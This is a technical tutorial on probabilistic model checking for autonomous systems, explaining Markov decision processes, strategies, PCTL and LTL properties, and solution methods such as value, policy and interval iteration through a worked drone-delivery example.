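# Probabilistic model checking of autonomous systems in uncertain and adversarial environments

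## Models, strategies and probabilistic properties

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, and writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, such as "the robot stays out of the hazard until it reaches the goal". A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes this probability from the whole model. The method began in the 1980s as a way to prove randomised algorithms correct. Engineers have since applied it to wireless protocols, airbag systems, pacemakers and, increasingly, robots and other autonomous systems.

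Probabilistic model checking suits autonomous systems because their behaviour depends on both chance and choice. A delivery robot's designer cannot know whether a person will step into the corridor, whether a sensor will misread a wall or whether a radio message will get through. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) uses probabilities to represent such uncertainty. The controller determines which corridor the robot takes, however, and that choice has no probability until someone has written the controller. Models in this field therefore represent chance and choice separately.

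### Inputs and outputs

A probabilistic model checker takes a model and a property and returns either a yes or no (is the probability of a crash below 0.01?) or a number (what is the probability of a crash?), depending on the property. If the model contains choices, the checker can also return a strategy, which is a rule for making those choices to maximize or minimize the number.

Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, show all of these outputs on a children's board game. Players throw a die and pick fruit from four trees, and they win if they clear the trees before a raven reaches the orchard. Four faces each name a fruit, one moves the raven, and one lets the player pick any fruit, which is the only real decision in the game. The model has 22,469 states. The model checker Storm computes a maximum winning probability of 0.6314 and a strategy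 that achieves it. It also computes the average length of a game, which lies between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds depending on the players' choices. The strategy can then be checked for other properties. Players who follow it pick all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, which a strategy aimed only at cherries would raise to 0.91.

Model checking without probabilities also takes a model and a property, but its models record only which moves are possible. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, give the example of establishing that two threads of a program never hold the same lock. This kind of check often doesn't distinguish enough for robots, because any robot that can crash fails the requirement "never crash", whether it crashes on one trip in ten or one in a billion.

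The more familiar way to estimate a probability from a model is simulation, which means running the model many times and counting how often the event occurs. Simulation does not need the full set of states, so it can handle models that are too big to build. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes statistical model checking, a branch of the field that attaches statistical guarantees to such estimates. It works best when the model contains no choices and the property concerns a limited stretch of time. One drawback of simulation is sampling error. If an event has a true probability of 0.95, an estimate from 1,000 runs will be off by up to about 1.4 percentage points in 95 cases out of 100, and rare failures need far more runs. Another drawback, probably more serious for autonomous systems, is that someone has to specify how the simulator makes every choice,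 and the estimate holds only for that way of choosing, whereas a model checker covers every way of choosing at once.

Hand calculations can also contain errors. Researchers who applied the model checker PRISM to a design for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts found an error in an earlier mathematical analysis of the same design. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker report in *Probabilistic Model Checking* that the error could make the circuit look either more or less reliable than it was.

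### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A drone waiting at a depot with a parcel can fly a short route, which is quick but risky, or a long route through a midpoint.

| State | Action | Next state and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| depot | short | goal 0.8, crash 0.1, depot 0.1 |
| depot | long | midpoint 0.9, depot 0.1 |
| midpoint | continue | goal 0.95, crash 0.05 |
| goal | stay | goal 1 |
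| crash | stay | crash 1 |

The return to the depot stands for an aborted take-off, after which the drone can try again by either route.

Suppose for now that the drone always takes the long route. No choices remain, so the model is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. Formally, a Markov chain is a tuple (S, s₀, P, L), where S is the set of states, s₀ is the initial state, P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and L attaches labels such as "goal" or "crash" to states so that properties can refer to them. For each s, the probabilities P(s, s′) sum to 1 over all s′. They depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it, so if the drone's battery matters, the state must include the battery level.

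A path is a sequence of states in which every step has a probability above zero. The probability of a finite path is the product of its steps, so the path depot, midpoint, goal has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The drone may also abort once and then succeed, with probability 0.1 × 0.855 = 0.0855, or abort twice, and so on. Adding all of these gives

0.855 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …) = 0.855 / 0.9 = 0.95.

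This is a reachability probability, the probability that a run ever enters a given set of states. Here the set contains just the goal.

A single infinite run often has probability zero, so probabilities are assigned to sets of runs instead. The standard construction gives the set of all runs that begin with a particular finite path the probability of that path. As Forejt and colleagues explain, this fixes a unique probability for every set of runs that the usual properties can describe. For example, the drone could in principle abort every take-off forever, and an ordinary model checker would report that run as a counterexample to "the drone eventually leaves the depot". The probability of n aborted take-offs in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so in the probabilistic analysis the drone leaves the depot with probability 1.

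Restoring the short route to the model gives the drone two actions at the depot and makes the model a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is a Markov chain with a choice of action in each state, where the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state. It replaces P with a set of actions A and a function δ, where δ(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states after action a in state s. Some actions may be available only in some states. For example, the drone cannot choose a route at the midpoint.

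A nondeterministic choice is one to which the model assigns no probability. In the drone example, a controller chooses the route, but Forejt and colleagues list other uses of nondeterminism. A modeller may not know how another component behaves or in what order concurrent components will act, or may want to leave part of the system unspecified. In each case the modeller can leave the choice open instead of inventing a probability for it. This is a large part of the appeal of MDPs for verification. If the modeller made up a probability of 0.5 for an unknown pedestrian stepping left, it would look like something the modeller knew, and every result computed from it would depend on that guess.

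### Strategies

In the MDP, the probability that the drone reaches the goal depends on its route, so it is defined only once we fix a strategy, a rule that chooses actions based on the history so far. Formally, a strategy is a function σ that maps each finite path to a probability distribution over the actions available in its last state.

A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, as in "always take the long route". A finite-memory strategy can also use limited information about the past, such as whether the drone has already aborted a take-off. Either kind may be deterministic, with a single action chosen each time, or randomised. For example, tossing a coin for the route at every visit to the depot is a memoryless randomised strategy.

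Fixing a strategy removes all the choices from an MDP and leaves the induced Markov chain, whose probabilities are those of the MDP under that strategy. In general, the chain's states are entire histories, so there are infinitely many of them. For a finite-memory strategy, histories that the strategy treats alike can be merged to give a finite chain. For example, the strategy "short route first, long route after any abort" induces a chain with two depot states, one for the first departure and one for all later ones. The drone succeeds on the first attempt with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 it returns to the depot and then takes the long route, from which it reaches the goal with probability 0.95. Its total probability of reaching the goal is therefore 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.895.

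There are infinitely many strategies for the drone. To find the best and worst of them, let x be the highest probability of reaching the goal from the depot. From the midpoint the probability is 0.95 whatever anyone decides. From the depot the best strategy takes whichever route gives more:

x = max{ 0.8 + 0.1x, 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1x }.

The terms in x account for the return to the depot, where the same decision comes up again. The second expression is always larger by 0.055, so the long route is best and x = 0.855 + 0.1x, which gives x = 0.95. The calculation for the lowest probability uses min instead of max. The short route gives the smaller value, so x = 0.8 + 0.1x, which gives x = 8/9, or about 0.889.

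These limits also hold for strategies that randomise or use memory. On either route, an attempt aborts with probability 0.1. An attempt that does not abort reaches the goal with probability 0.8/0.9 = 8/9 on the short route and 0.95 on the long one. Any strategy chooses one of these routes at each attempt, possibly at random, so its probability of success is a weighted average of 8/9 and 0.95. For the coin-tossing strategy, this is about 0.919. More generally, in any finite MDP, memoryless deterministic strategies attain both the maximum and minimum reachability probabilities.

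With a deadline, however, the best strategy may need memory. Suppose the drone has to arrive within two steps. Always taking the short route achieves this with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and always taking the long route with probability 0.855. It is better to start on the long route and switch to the short one after an abort, because the long route cannot succeed with only one step left. This strategy succeeds with probability 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.935, while no memoryless strategy, even a randomised one, does better than 0.88. The best action at the depot depends on how much time is left, which the state does not record. Kwiatkowska and colleagues find the same effect for a robot on a small grid with a three-step deadline. In one square, the optimal strategy heads east if the robot arrives there after one step and west if it arrives after two.

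### The property language

The most common language for stating requirements on these models is PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic. It has formulas about states, written φ below, and formulas about paths, written ψ:

```
φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P⋈p [ψ]
ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ
```

Here a is a label such as "goal", p is a probability, k is a number of steps, and ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. The path formulas mean the following.

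- X φ ("next"): φ holds in the next state.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): φ₂ holds at some point, and φ₁ holds at every step before it.
- φ₁ U≤k φ₂ ("bounded until"): the same, with φ₂ holding within k steps.

Two abbreviations are common in practice. F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ. G φ ("always") means that φ never fails, that is, ¬F ¬φ. Both also have step-bounded versions.

"Until" is stronger here than in everyday English. The formula "¬crash U goal" is false if the drone never reaches the goal, even if it never crashes. The formula "G ¬crash" requires only that the drone never crashes.

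The P operator turns a statement about paths into a statement about a state. In a Markov chain, P≥0.9 [F goal] holds in a state if runs from that state reach the goal with probability at least 0.9. In an MDP, the probability must meet the bound under every strategy, as *The P operator* in the PRISM manual states. A lower bound therefore applies to the minimum probability over all strategies, and an upper bound applies to the maximum.

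P formulas can sit inside one another. One case study cited by Forejt and colleagues contains the requirement

¬oper → P≥1 [F (P>0.99 [G≤100 oper])].

In words, if the system is down, then with probability 1 it reaches a state from which it has a greater than 99 per cent chance of staying up for 100 time units.

Computing a probability is often more useful than testing it against a threshold. In PRISM, the query P=? [F error] returns the probability of reaching an error state in a Markov chain, while P>0.5 [F error] returns true or false depending on whether that probability exceeds 0.5. For an MDP, the numerical query must use Pmin=? or Pmax=? to specify the minimum or maximum probability.

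To measure energy, time or the number of tasks completed, a modeller adds a reward structure, which assigns a non-negative number to each state or action, and uses the R operator to refer to expected totals. A reward can also be a quantity to be kept low, such as energy use. R{r}≤q [C≤k] means that the expected amount of reward r accumulated over the first k steps is at most q, and R{r}≤q [F φ] means the same for the reward accumulated before φ first holds. Replacing C≤k with I=k bounds the expected reward at step k alone. In an MDP, the bound must hold under every strategy, as with P.

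Here are five requirements for a mobile robot, adapted from examples in surveys by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker. The reward "steps" is 1 for each action, and "visits" is 1 in each hazard state.

| Requirement in words | Formula |
|---|---|
| The robot reaches the goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8. | P≥0.8 [F≤10 goal] |
| With probability at least 0.9 it never enters a hazard. | P≥0.9 [G ¬hazard] |
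| What is the best chance of getting to the goal without first entering a hazard? | Pmax=? [¬hazard U goal] |
| On average it enters a hazard at most 1.5 times in the first 20 steps. | R{visits}≤1.5 [C≤20] |
| How few steps, on average, does it need to reach the goal? | Rmin=?{steps} [F goal] |

The last of these, the drone's expected number of steps to the goal, is infinite under every strategy. By the usual definition, a run that never reaches the goal accumulates infinite reward, and the drone always has at least a 0.05 probability of crashing. A sensible query would be for the expected number of steps until the drone either reaches the goal or crashes, R{steps} [F (goal ∨ crash)]. This is 10/9 for the short route and 19/9 for the long one, so the longer, safer route takes one more step on average.

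PCTL requires a P around every temporal operator, so it cannot express some natural missions. For example, "visit the sensor and afterwards return to base" is written F (sensor ∧ F base), with one "eventually" directly inside another. Linear temporal logic (LTL) allows this nesting and patterns such as G F base, "visit the base again and again forever". Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a property language for PRISM that draws on PCTL and LTL and adds reward operators. The more complex LTL formulas require an extra automata construction before probabilities can be computed.

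### Verification and synthesis

The requirement P≥0.9 [F goal] for the drone can be treated as a verification problem or a synthesis problem. Verification checks whether the probability of reaching the goal is at least 0.9 under every strategy. It fails here because the minimum probability is 8/9, and the strategy "always take the short route" violates the requirement. Synthesis looks for one strategy under which the probability is at least 0.9. It succeeds because "always take the long route" gives 0.95. Both tasks succeed for any threshold up to 8/9, and both fail for any threshold above 0.95. For thresholds in between, verification fails and synthesis succeeds.

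Whether to use the minimum or maximum probability depends on who controls the nondeterminism. If a dispatcher outside the engineer's control picks the route, or if the dispatching software does not exist yet, only the minimum gives any assurance. If the engineer is writing the dispatching software, the maximum is the right number, because the software can follow the strategy that achieves it. It is easy to quote the maximum by mistake when the dispatcher is outside the engineer's control, because the two queries differ by only two letters. Once the route is fixed, the minimum and maximum are equal, because the induced Markov chain has no choices left. The long-route chain satisfies P≥0.9 [F goal].

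Under the "every strategy" reading, a formula and its apparent opposite can both be false. For the drone, P≥0.9 [F goal] is false because some strategy reaches the goal with probability below 0.9, and P<0.9 [F goal] is false because the long route gives more than 0.9. Forejt and colleagues use this reading of negation to express synthesis in the language of verification. "Some strategy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9" is equivalent to ¬P<0.9 [F goal], which means that not every strategy stays below 0.9. The translation works for simple formulas like this one, but not for everything an engineer might want a single strategy to achieve.

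In many real systems, the controller makes some choices, and people or attackers outside its control make others. An MDP has only one kind of nondeterminism, so its analysis must treat all choices as helping to meet the requirement or all as working against it. Stochastic games remove this limitation by assigning the choices to different players.

### From randomised algorithms to controllers

Vardi and, separately, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis developed the earliest algorithms for checking probabilistic programs against linear temporal logic in the 1980s. The main motivation was randomised algorithms, because it is hard to reason by hand about interacting processes that toss coins. Hansson and Jonsson then introduced PCTL for Markov chains, to express requirements such as a 98 per cent chance of service within two seconds of a request. In 1995 Bianco and de Alfaro gave algorithms for systems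 that also contain nondeterminism. Work on the tool PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998 and the first public release came in 2001, according to *PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2024). Early applications were mainly to randomised protocols. In 2005 McIver and Morgan used probabilistic model checking to support a conjecture about the worst starting position for a self-stabilising algorithm, one that recovers by itself from any faulty state. The conjecture took more than ten years to prove. The first papers on another tool, Storm, appeared in 2016 and 2017. Both tools are under active development, with Storm 1.13.0 released in May 2026 and PRISM 4.11 in October 2026.

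Early studies mostly checked finished designs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues see a clear trend in recent years towards synthesising "correct-by-construction" controllers, where the engineer specifies the desired behaviour and the tool produces a strategy that achieves it in the model. They find the trend most apparent in robotics, and connect it with growing contact between verification and the parts of artificial intelligence, such as planning and reinforcement learning, that already used MDPs. Little new mathematics was needed at first, because a model checker that computes the maximum probability for an MDP has already done most of the computation needed to find the strategy.

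## Computing probabilities for a single agent

One equation with one unknown gave the drone's best chance of reaching its goal. A realistic model has an unknown for every state, often millions in total. These unknowns depend on each other, so a model checker solves for them together. It first searches the graph of states to find those whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, then uses a numerical method to compute the rest.

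### States with probability 0 or 1

To find the states where the maximum probability of reaching a set of target states T is 0, the checker works backwards from T. It repeatedly adds every state with an action that can lead in one step to a state already in the set, until there are no more to add. No strategy can reach T from the remaining states. For the drone, the search starts from the goal, adds the depot and the midpoint, and leaves out the crash state.

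For the minimum probability, the checker adds a state only if every action available there can lead into the set. Each state left outside therefore has an action that keeps the system outside, and a strategy can use these actions to avoid T forever. Suppose the drone gains a "wait" action at the depot that keeps it there with probability 1. The search no longer adds the depot, so the minimum probability of reaching the goal from there drops from 8/9 to 0, while the maximum remains 0.95.

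The checker finds the states with maximum probability 1 by repeating a backward search from T. All states begin as candidates. Each search adds a state only if it has an action that can lead into the set found so far and cannot lead outside the candidates. States that the search misses stop being candidates, and the search repeats on the smaller set until no more drop out. From each remaining state, a strategy can keep trying to reach T without risking getting stuck. In the drone example, only the goal state remains, because every flight might crash.

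These searches depend only on whether each transition is possible, so they treat a transition of probability 10⁻¹² the same as one of probability 0.5. Kwiatkowska and Parker point out in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* that the answers therefore contain no rounding error. In their example of a six-state Markov chain, the search determines the probabilities for four states, leaving two linear equations to solve by hand. Checking a requirement such as "the processes elect a leader with probability 1" needs no numerical computation.

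### Equations and linear programming

Let x(s) be the maximum probability of reaching T from state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equations:

```
x(s) = 1                                  if s is in T
x(s) = 0                                  if the search found maximum probability 0
x(s) = max over a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′)   otherwise
```

The sum runs over all next states s′. The same equations work for an "until" property such as ¬hazard U goal if every hazard state is given the value 0. For a Markov chain, the equations have no maximum, so they are linear and a standard method such as Gaussian elimination solves them.

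Linear programming deals with the maximum by replacing it with inequalities. If x(s) is the largest of several numbers, it is at least as large as each of them, and it is the smallest number for which that holds. For the drone without the "wait" action, the program is to minimise x(depot) + x(midpoint) subject to

```
x(depot)    ≥ 0.8 + 0.1 · x(depot)
x(depot)    ≥ 0.9 · x(midpoint) + 0.1 · x(depot)
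x(midpoint) ≥ 0.95
```

The first line requires x(depot) to be at least 8/9. With x(midpoint) = 0.95, the second requires x(depot) to be at least 0.95, so both variables equal 0.95 in the solution. For minimum probabilities, the inequalities are reversed and the program maximises the sum.

Reachability in MDPs can be solved in polynomial time because linear programs can. Until recently, the known polynomial-time methods for general linear programs, starting with Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, were only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the input. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, this number is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints alone. In November 2026 OpenAI published such an algorithm for linear programming, settling what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly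 poly LP!*, counts among the two big open problems in optimisation.

The number of operations needed for MDP reachability is therefore bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however finely the modeller specifies the probabilities. Ye had earlier proved a strongly polynomial bound for discounted MDPs, according to *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026). In a discounted MDP, a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, for some γ below 1, whereas reachability probabilities are not discounted. The new bound doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is fast in practice, and Forejt and colleagues had found that existing linear programming methods could not handle the model sizes common in verification.

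### Policy iteration

Policy iteration searches through strategies ("policy" is another name for a strategy). It starts with any memoryless deterministic strategy and computes the probability of reaching T from each state under it, which is a Markov chain problem. At each state where some other action, followed by the current strategy, would do strictly better, it switches to that action. It then recomputes the probabilities.

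The drone's initial strategy is to take the short route, which gives x(depot) = 8/9 and x(midpoint) = 0.95. Taking the long route once and then reverting to the short one would give 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 8/9, or about 0.944. This is higher than 8/9, so the strategy switches to the long route, which raises x(depot) to 0.95. Taking the short route once would now give 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.895, which is lower, so the method stops because no switch improves the strategy.

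Policy iteration must stop, because it never repeats a strategy and there are finitely many memoryless deterministic ones. But a model with n states and two actions in each has 2ⁿ of them. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, note that a version which improves only one state at a time can need exponentially many rounds. In the benchmarks that Forejt and colleagues ran, however, policy iteration examined only between 1 and 52 strategies on models with up to 1.9 million states.

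### Value iteration

Most model checking tools use value iteration, which repeatedly updates every state from its successors. It starts with 1 for the target states and 0 for all others, and then applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equations again and again. For the drone:

| Update | Depot | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.935 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.9485 | 0.95 |
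| 4 | 0.94985 | 0.95 |

At the first update, the short route looks better because the midpoint's value is still 0. From the second update on, the long route looks better, and each update reduces the error at the depot by a factor of ten.

The value after n updates is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps. For example, the 0.935 in the table is the drone's best chance with a two-step deadline. A property with a deadline of k steps needs exactly k updates. Without a deadline, the values only approach the answer, so updating usually stops once no state's value changes by more than a small threshold, commonly 10⁻⁶.

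One common refinement, Gauss–Seidel value iteration, uses each new value as soon as it is available. If it updates the midpoint before the depot, the depot's values run 0.855, 0.9405, 0.94905. Forejt and colleagues compared the methods on a computer with 8 GB of memory, stopping at 10⁻⁶. These are three of their eight problems:

| Model and query | States | Value iteration (updates) | Gauss–Seidel | Policy iteration |
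|---|---|---|---|---|
| randomised consensus, disagreement | 166,016 | 637.6 s (90,861) | 336.5 s | 533.3 s |
| wireless network, collisions | 1,591,710 | 2.34 s (825) | 0.97 s | 2.58 s |
| automatic address configuration, correctness | 1,870,338 | 16.6 s (345) | 14.4 s | 24.8 s |

The smallest model, the consensus protocol, took by far the longest. It needs many updates because its processes toss coins repeatedly before reaching a decision, and probability reaches the final states slowly. The number of states is therefore a poor predictor of how long value iteration will take.

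When computing maximum probabilities, a model checker cannot build a strategy by picking just any action that attains the maximum. Suppose the drone has its "wait" action again. Once the depot has the value 0.95, waiting there also appears to be worth 0.95, since it leads back to the depot. The drone might then wait forever and never reach the goal. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by recording an action during value iteration and replacing it only when another is strictly better.

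The checker computes expected rewards the same way, adding each state's reward to the right-hand side of its equation. It must first use graph search to find the states that reach the target with probability 1, because the expected reward from any other state is infinite.

For a nested formula such as P≥1 [F (P>0.99 [G≤100 oper])], the checker evaluates the inner formula first. It computes the probability, from each state, that the system stays operational for 100 time units. It labels the states where this probability exceeds 0.99, then solves a reachability problem with the labelled states as the target. This takes time linear in the length of the formula and polynomial in the size of the model.

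### Missions in linear temporal logic

The current state doesn't always show how much of an LTL mission is already done. Suppose the drone has to inspect two sensors, A and B, in either order, and must not enter the hazard before it has finished:

(¬hazard U A) ∧ (¬hazard U B)

The drone's battery lasts for one flight, so the drone has to return to the depot between inspections. A flight from the depot reaches A with probability 0.98 and B with probability 0.9, and otherwise ends in the hazard, which the drone cannot leave. Flights back to the depot always succeed. At the depot, the right action depends on which sensor the drone has already inspected.

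The standard solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the label of each state the drone visits and keeps track of progress. For this mission it has five states:

| Progress so far | Reads A | Reads B | Reads hazard | Reads no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing inspected | A inspected | B inspected | failed | nothing inspected |
| A inspected | A inspected | complete | failed | A inspected |
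| B inspected | complete | B inspected | failed | B inspected |
| complete | complete | complete | complete | complete |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The checker then builds the product of the MDP and the automaton. Each product state pairs an MDP state with an automaton state, such as (depot, A inspected). The actions and probabilities come from the MDP, and the automaton moves according to the label of the MDP state reached. Four drone states and five automaton states give 20 pairs, of which 10 can occur. Completing the mission is now a reachability problem on the product, with every "complete" pair as a target.

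Flying to the two sensors in either order succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. The optimal strategy is memoryless on the product, and the only memory it needs on the original MDP is the state of the automaton. A drone that always flew to the same sensor from the depot would never finish. If it tossed a fair coin before each flight, it would succeed with probability about 0.833, because it would sometimes risk a flight to a sensor it had already inspected.

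#### Requirements without an end

This mission succeeds or fails after finitely many steps, but no finite number of steps can settle a requirement such as "inspect A again and again forever", written G F A. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a method for such formulas that uses deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets of states (L, K), and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. The automaton must be deterministic, so that from any state each label leads to exactly one next state. If there were a choice of next states, the right choice could depend on random events that have not happened yet, such as whether the drone will pass the hazard again, and the product could then give too low a probability.

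Whether the automaton accepts a run of the product depends on which states the run visits infinitely often. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, such that these actions never lead out of the set and can lead from any state in it to any other. Once inside an end component, a strategy can remain there forever and visit all its states infinitely often. Under every strategy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state of L and at least one of K. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component, which the methods above can compute. The minimum is 1 minus the maximum probability of satisfying the negated formula.

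For the drone, the probability of visiting A infinitely often (G F A) is 0. Every flight to A has a 2 per cent chance of ending in the hazard, so no end component contains A. The probability would still be 0 if the chance were one in a billion, because a drone that keeps flying to A forever will eventually end up in the hazard. To get a useful probability for a patrol, an engineer has to limit the patrol's length.

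The method takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The first exponential comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, and the second from making that automaton deterministic. For Markov chains, other methods take only single exponential time in the length of the formula. Mission formulas are usually short, and many have automata far smaller than the worst case. Even so, the task of inspecting n sensors in any order needs an automaton with 2ⁿ + 1 states, one for each set of sensors already inspected and one for failure. With ten sensors, the product can have up to 1,025 times as many states as the original model.

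### When value iteration stops too early

A small change from one update to the next doesn't mean the values are close to the answer. Suppose the drone hovers over a landing pad, waiting for a gap in the wind. In each time step it keeps hovering with probability 0.999999. Otherwise it lands safely or crashes, with equal probability. It will eventually do one or the other, so the probability of a safe landing is 0.5.

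Value iteration starts at 0, and the first update gives 0.0000005. The change is less than 10⁻⁶, so a program with that threshold stops and returns this value. With a relative threshold, which compares the change with the current value, the program runs longer but still stops too early. After n updates the value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.999999ⁿ), and the relative change falls below 10⁻⁶ after about 690,000 updates, when the value is about 0.25.

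By symmetry, the program would also return 0.0000005 for the probability of a crash. Value iteration starts from zero and increases, so its error is always an underestimate. Underestimating is dangerous for a requirement like "the probability of a crash is below 0.01", which the drone would seem to meet easily.

Forejt and colleagues warn that the stopping test does not guarantee any level of accuracy, and in their small example a threshold of 0.001 leaves an error of 0.0015. When Volk and colleagues loosen Storm's precision from the default 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, the maximum winning probability it computes for the orchard game is 0.5815 instead of 0.6314. Quatmann and Katoen (2018) report in *Sound Value Iteration* that the problem also affects practical benchmarks, and that both PRISM and Storm used value iteration by default at the time.

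#### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once starting from 0 and once from 1 (except at states where the graph search found probability 0). The two runs give lower and upper bounds on the true values, and the program stops when the bounds are close enough. For the hovering drone, the gap after n updates is 0.999999ⁿ. It takes about 13.8 million updates to bring this below 10⁻⁶, which is slow, but the program no longer stops with a wrong answer.

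End components can prevent the upper run from converging. With the "wait" action, the drone's equation at the depot is

x = max{ 0.8 + 0.1x, 0.855 + 0.1x, x },

and every number from 0.95 to 1 solves it. Value iteration from below still converges to 0.95, the smallest solution and the true probability. From above, the depot starts at 1, and waiting keeps it at 1 forever. The repair is to collapse each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. This doesn't change the maximum probability, since a strategy gains nothing by staying in an end component that contains no target. Here it simply deletes "wait". The upper values at the depot then run 1, 1, 0.955, 0.9505, 0.95005, while after the same four updates the lower value is 0.94985. Minimum probabilities don't have this difficulty, because the graph search has already given the value 0 to any state from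 which a strategy can avoid the target forever.

Expected rewards have no natural upper limit like 1, so interval iteration must first compute a starting point that is certainly high enough.

Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration doesn't need an initial upper bound. Alongside the probability x of reaching the target within k steps, it computes the probability y that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. The hovering drone's true probability v satisfies v = x + yv, so v = x / (1 − y). After one update, x is 0.0000005 and y is 0.999999, which gives exactly 0.5. In a larger model, the ratio x / (1 − y) varies between states, and its smallest and largest values provide the bounds.

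Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound and then tests it. It runs ordinary value iteration until the values seem to have settled, adds a small margin to get the guess, and applies one more update. If no value rises, the guess is a proven upper bound. For the hovering drone, a guess of 0.0000015 rises to about 0.000002, so the method rejects it and continues iterating.

### Certificates and verified code

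Even a sound algorithm can give a wrong answer if its implementation is faulty. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list possible causes of wrong results: bugs, unsound algorithms, floating-point rounding and errors in outside libraries such as commercial linear programming solvers. They have the model checker output its result with a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

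An upper bound is easy to certify. The certificate assigns a number to each state, and the checker applies one Bellman update to these numbers using exact fractions. If no number rises, each is an upper bound for its state. To show that the drone's maximum probability is at most 0.96, the certificate assigns 0.96 to the depot, 0.95 to the midpoint, 1 to the goal and 0 to the crash state. The update lowers the depot's number to 0.855 + 0.096 = 0.951 and leaves the others unchanged, so the bound holds.

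Checking that no number falls is not enough to prove a lower bound. If the drone can wait, the false claim "the probability at the depot is 1" passes this check, because waiting preserves the 1. The certificate must therefore also give each state a distance to the target, measured only along actions that support the claimed numbers. Waiting is the only action that supports a claim of 1 at the depot, but it never brings the drone closer to the target, so the depot has no finite distance and the claim fails. A claim of 0.94 passes because the long route supports it and leads to the target in two steps.

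Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and proved their certificate checker correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They generated certificates using either policy iteration with exact fractions or interval iteration in floating-point arithmetic. With normal rounding, interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. It did better when they rounded the lower bounds down and the upper bounds up, and better again when they also mixed some of the old value into each update. Together, exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. Neither method was better on every instance, and the researchers found that value iteration's advantage over policy iteration was less dramatic than commonly believed.

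Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as the ordinary computation with exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually timed out for those with more than ten million. The proof of correctness doesn't cover the step that turns an engineer's model description into states and transitions, so a mistake there would lead to a valid certificate for the wrong MDP.

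Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, verified the solver itself. Their proof runs from the mathematical definition of an MDP to low-level code, including the direction of every rounding, and the program is competitive in speed with existing tools. Its answers therefore don't need individual certificates. However, the proof applies only to that program, whereas a certificate checker can check results from any solver that writes the right format.

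### Several objectives at once

Engineers usually want a strategy to meet more than one requirement. Suppose the drone on its original delivery must reach the goal with probability at least 0.92 and take no more than 1.5 steps on average before it either arrives or crashes. The long route meets the first requirement but takes 2.11 steps on average, while the short route meets the second but succeeds with probability only 0.889. No strategy meets both requirements, and checking each one separately would not have revealed this.

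Multi-objective model checking looks for one strategy that meets all the requirements. A linear program can do it if its variables are the expected number of times that the strategy uses each action. Let u be the expected number of departures by the short route and w the expected number by the long one. The drone starts at the depot once and returns after a tenth of its departures, so

u + w = 1 + 0.1(u + w),

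which makes u + w equal to 10/9. The probability of success is 0.8u + 0.855w, and the expected number of steps is u + 1.9w. Both are linear, so each requirement adds one inequality. To succeed with probability 0.92, the drone needs w to be at least 0.566, and then it takes at least 1.62 steps on average. The strategy that achieves this chooses the long route with probability about 0.51 at each departure. In single-objective reachability a strategy never gains by randomising, but here it may have to. The two memoryless deterministic strategies reach only the two ends of the trade-off.

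The Pareto curve contains every achievable combination of values in which no strategy can improve one value without worsening another. For the drone, it is a straight line from (0.889, 1.11) to (0.95, 2.11), where the first number is the probability of success and the second is the expected number of steps. Each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.16 expected steps. For larger models, a checker can trace the curve by giving each objective a weight, finding the best strategy for the weighted sum, and repeating with other weights. Each solution gives a point on the curve and a line that bounds the values any strategy can achieve.

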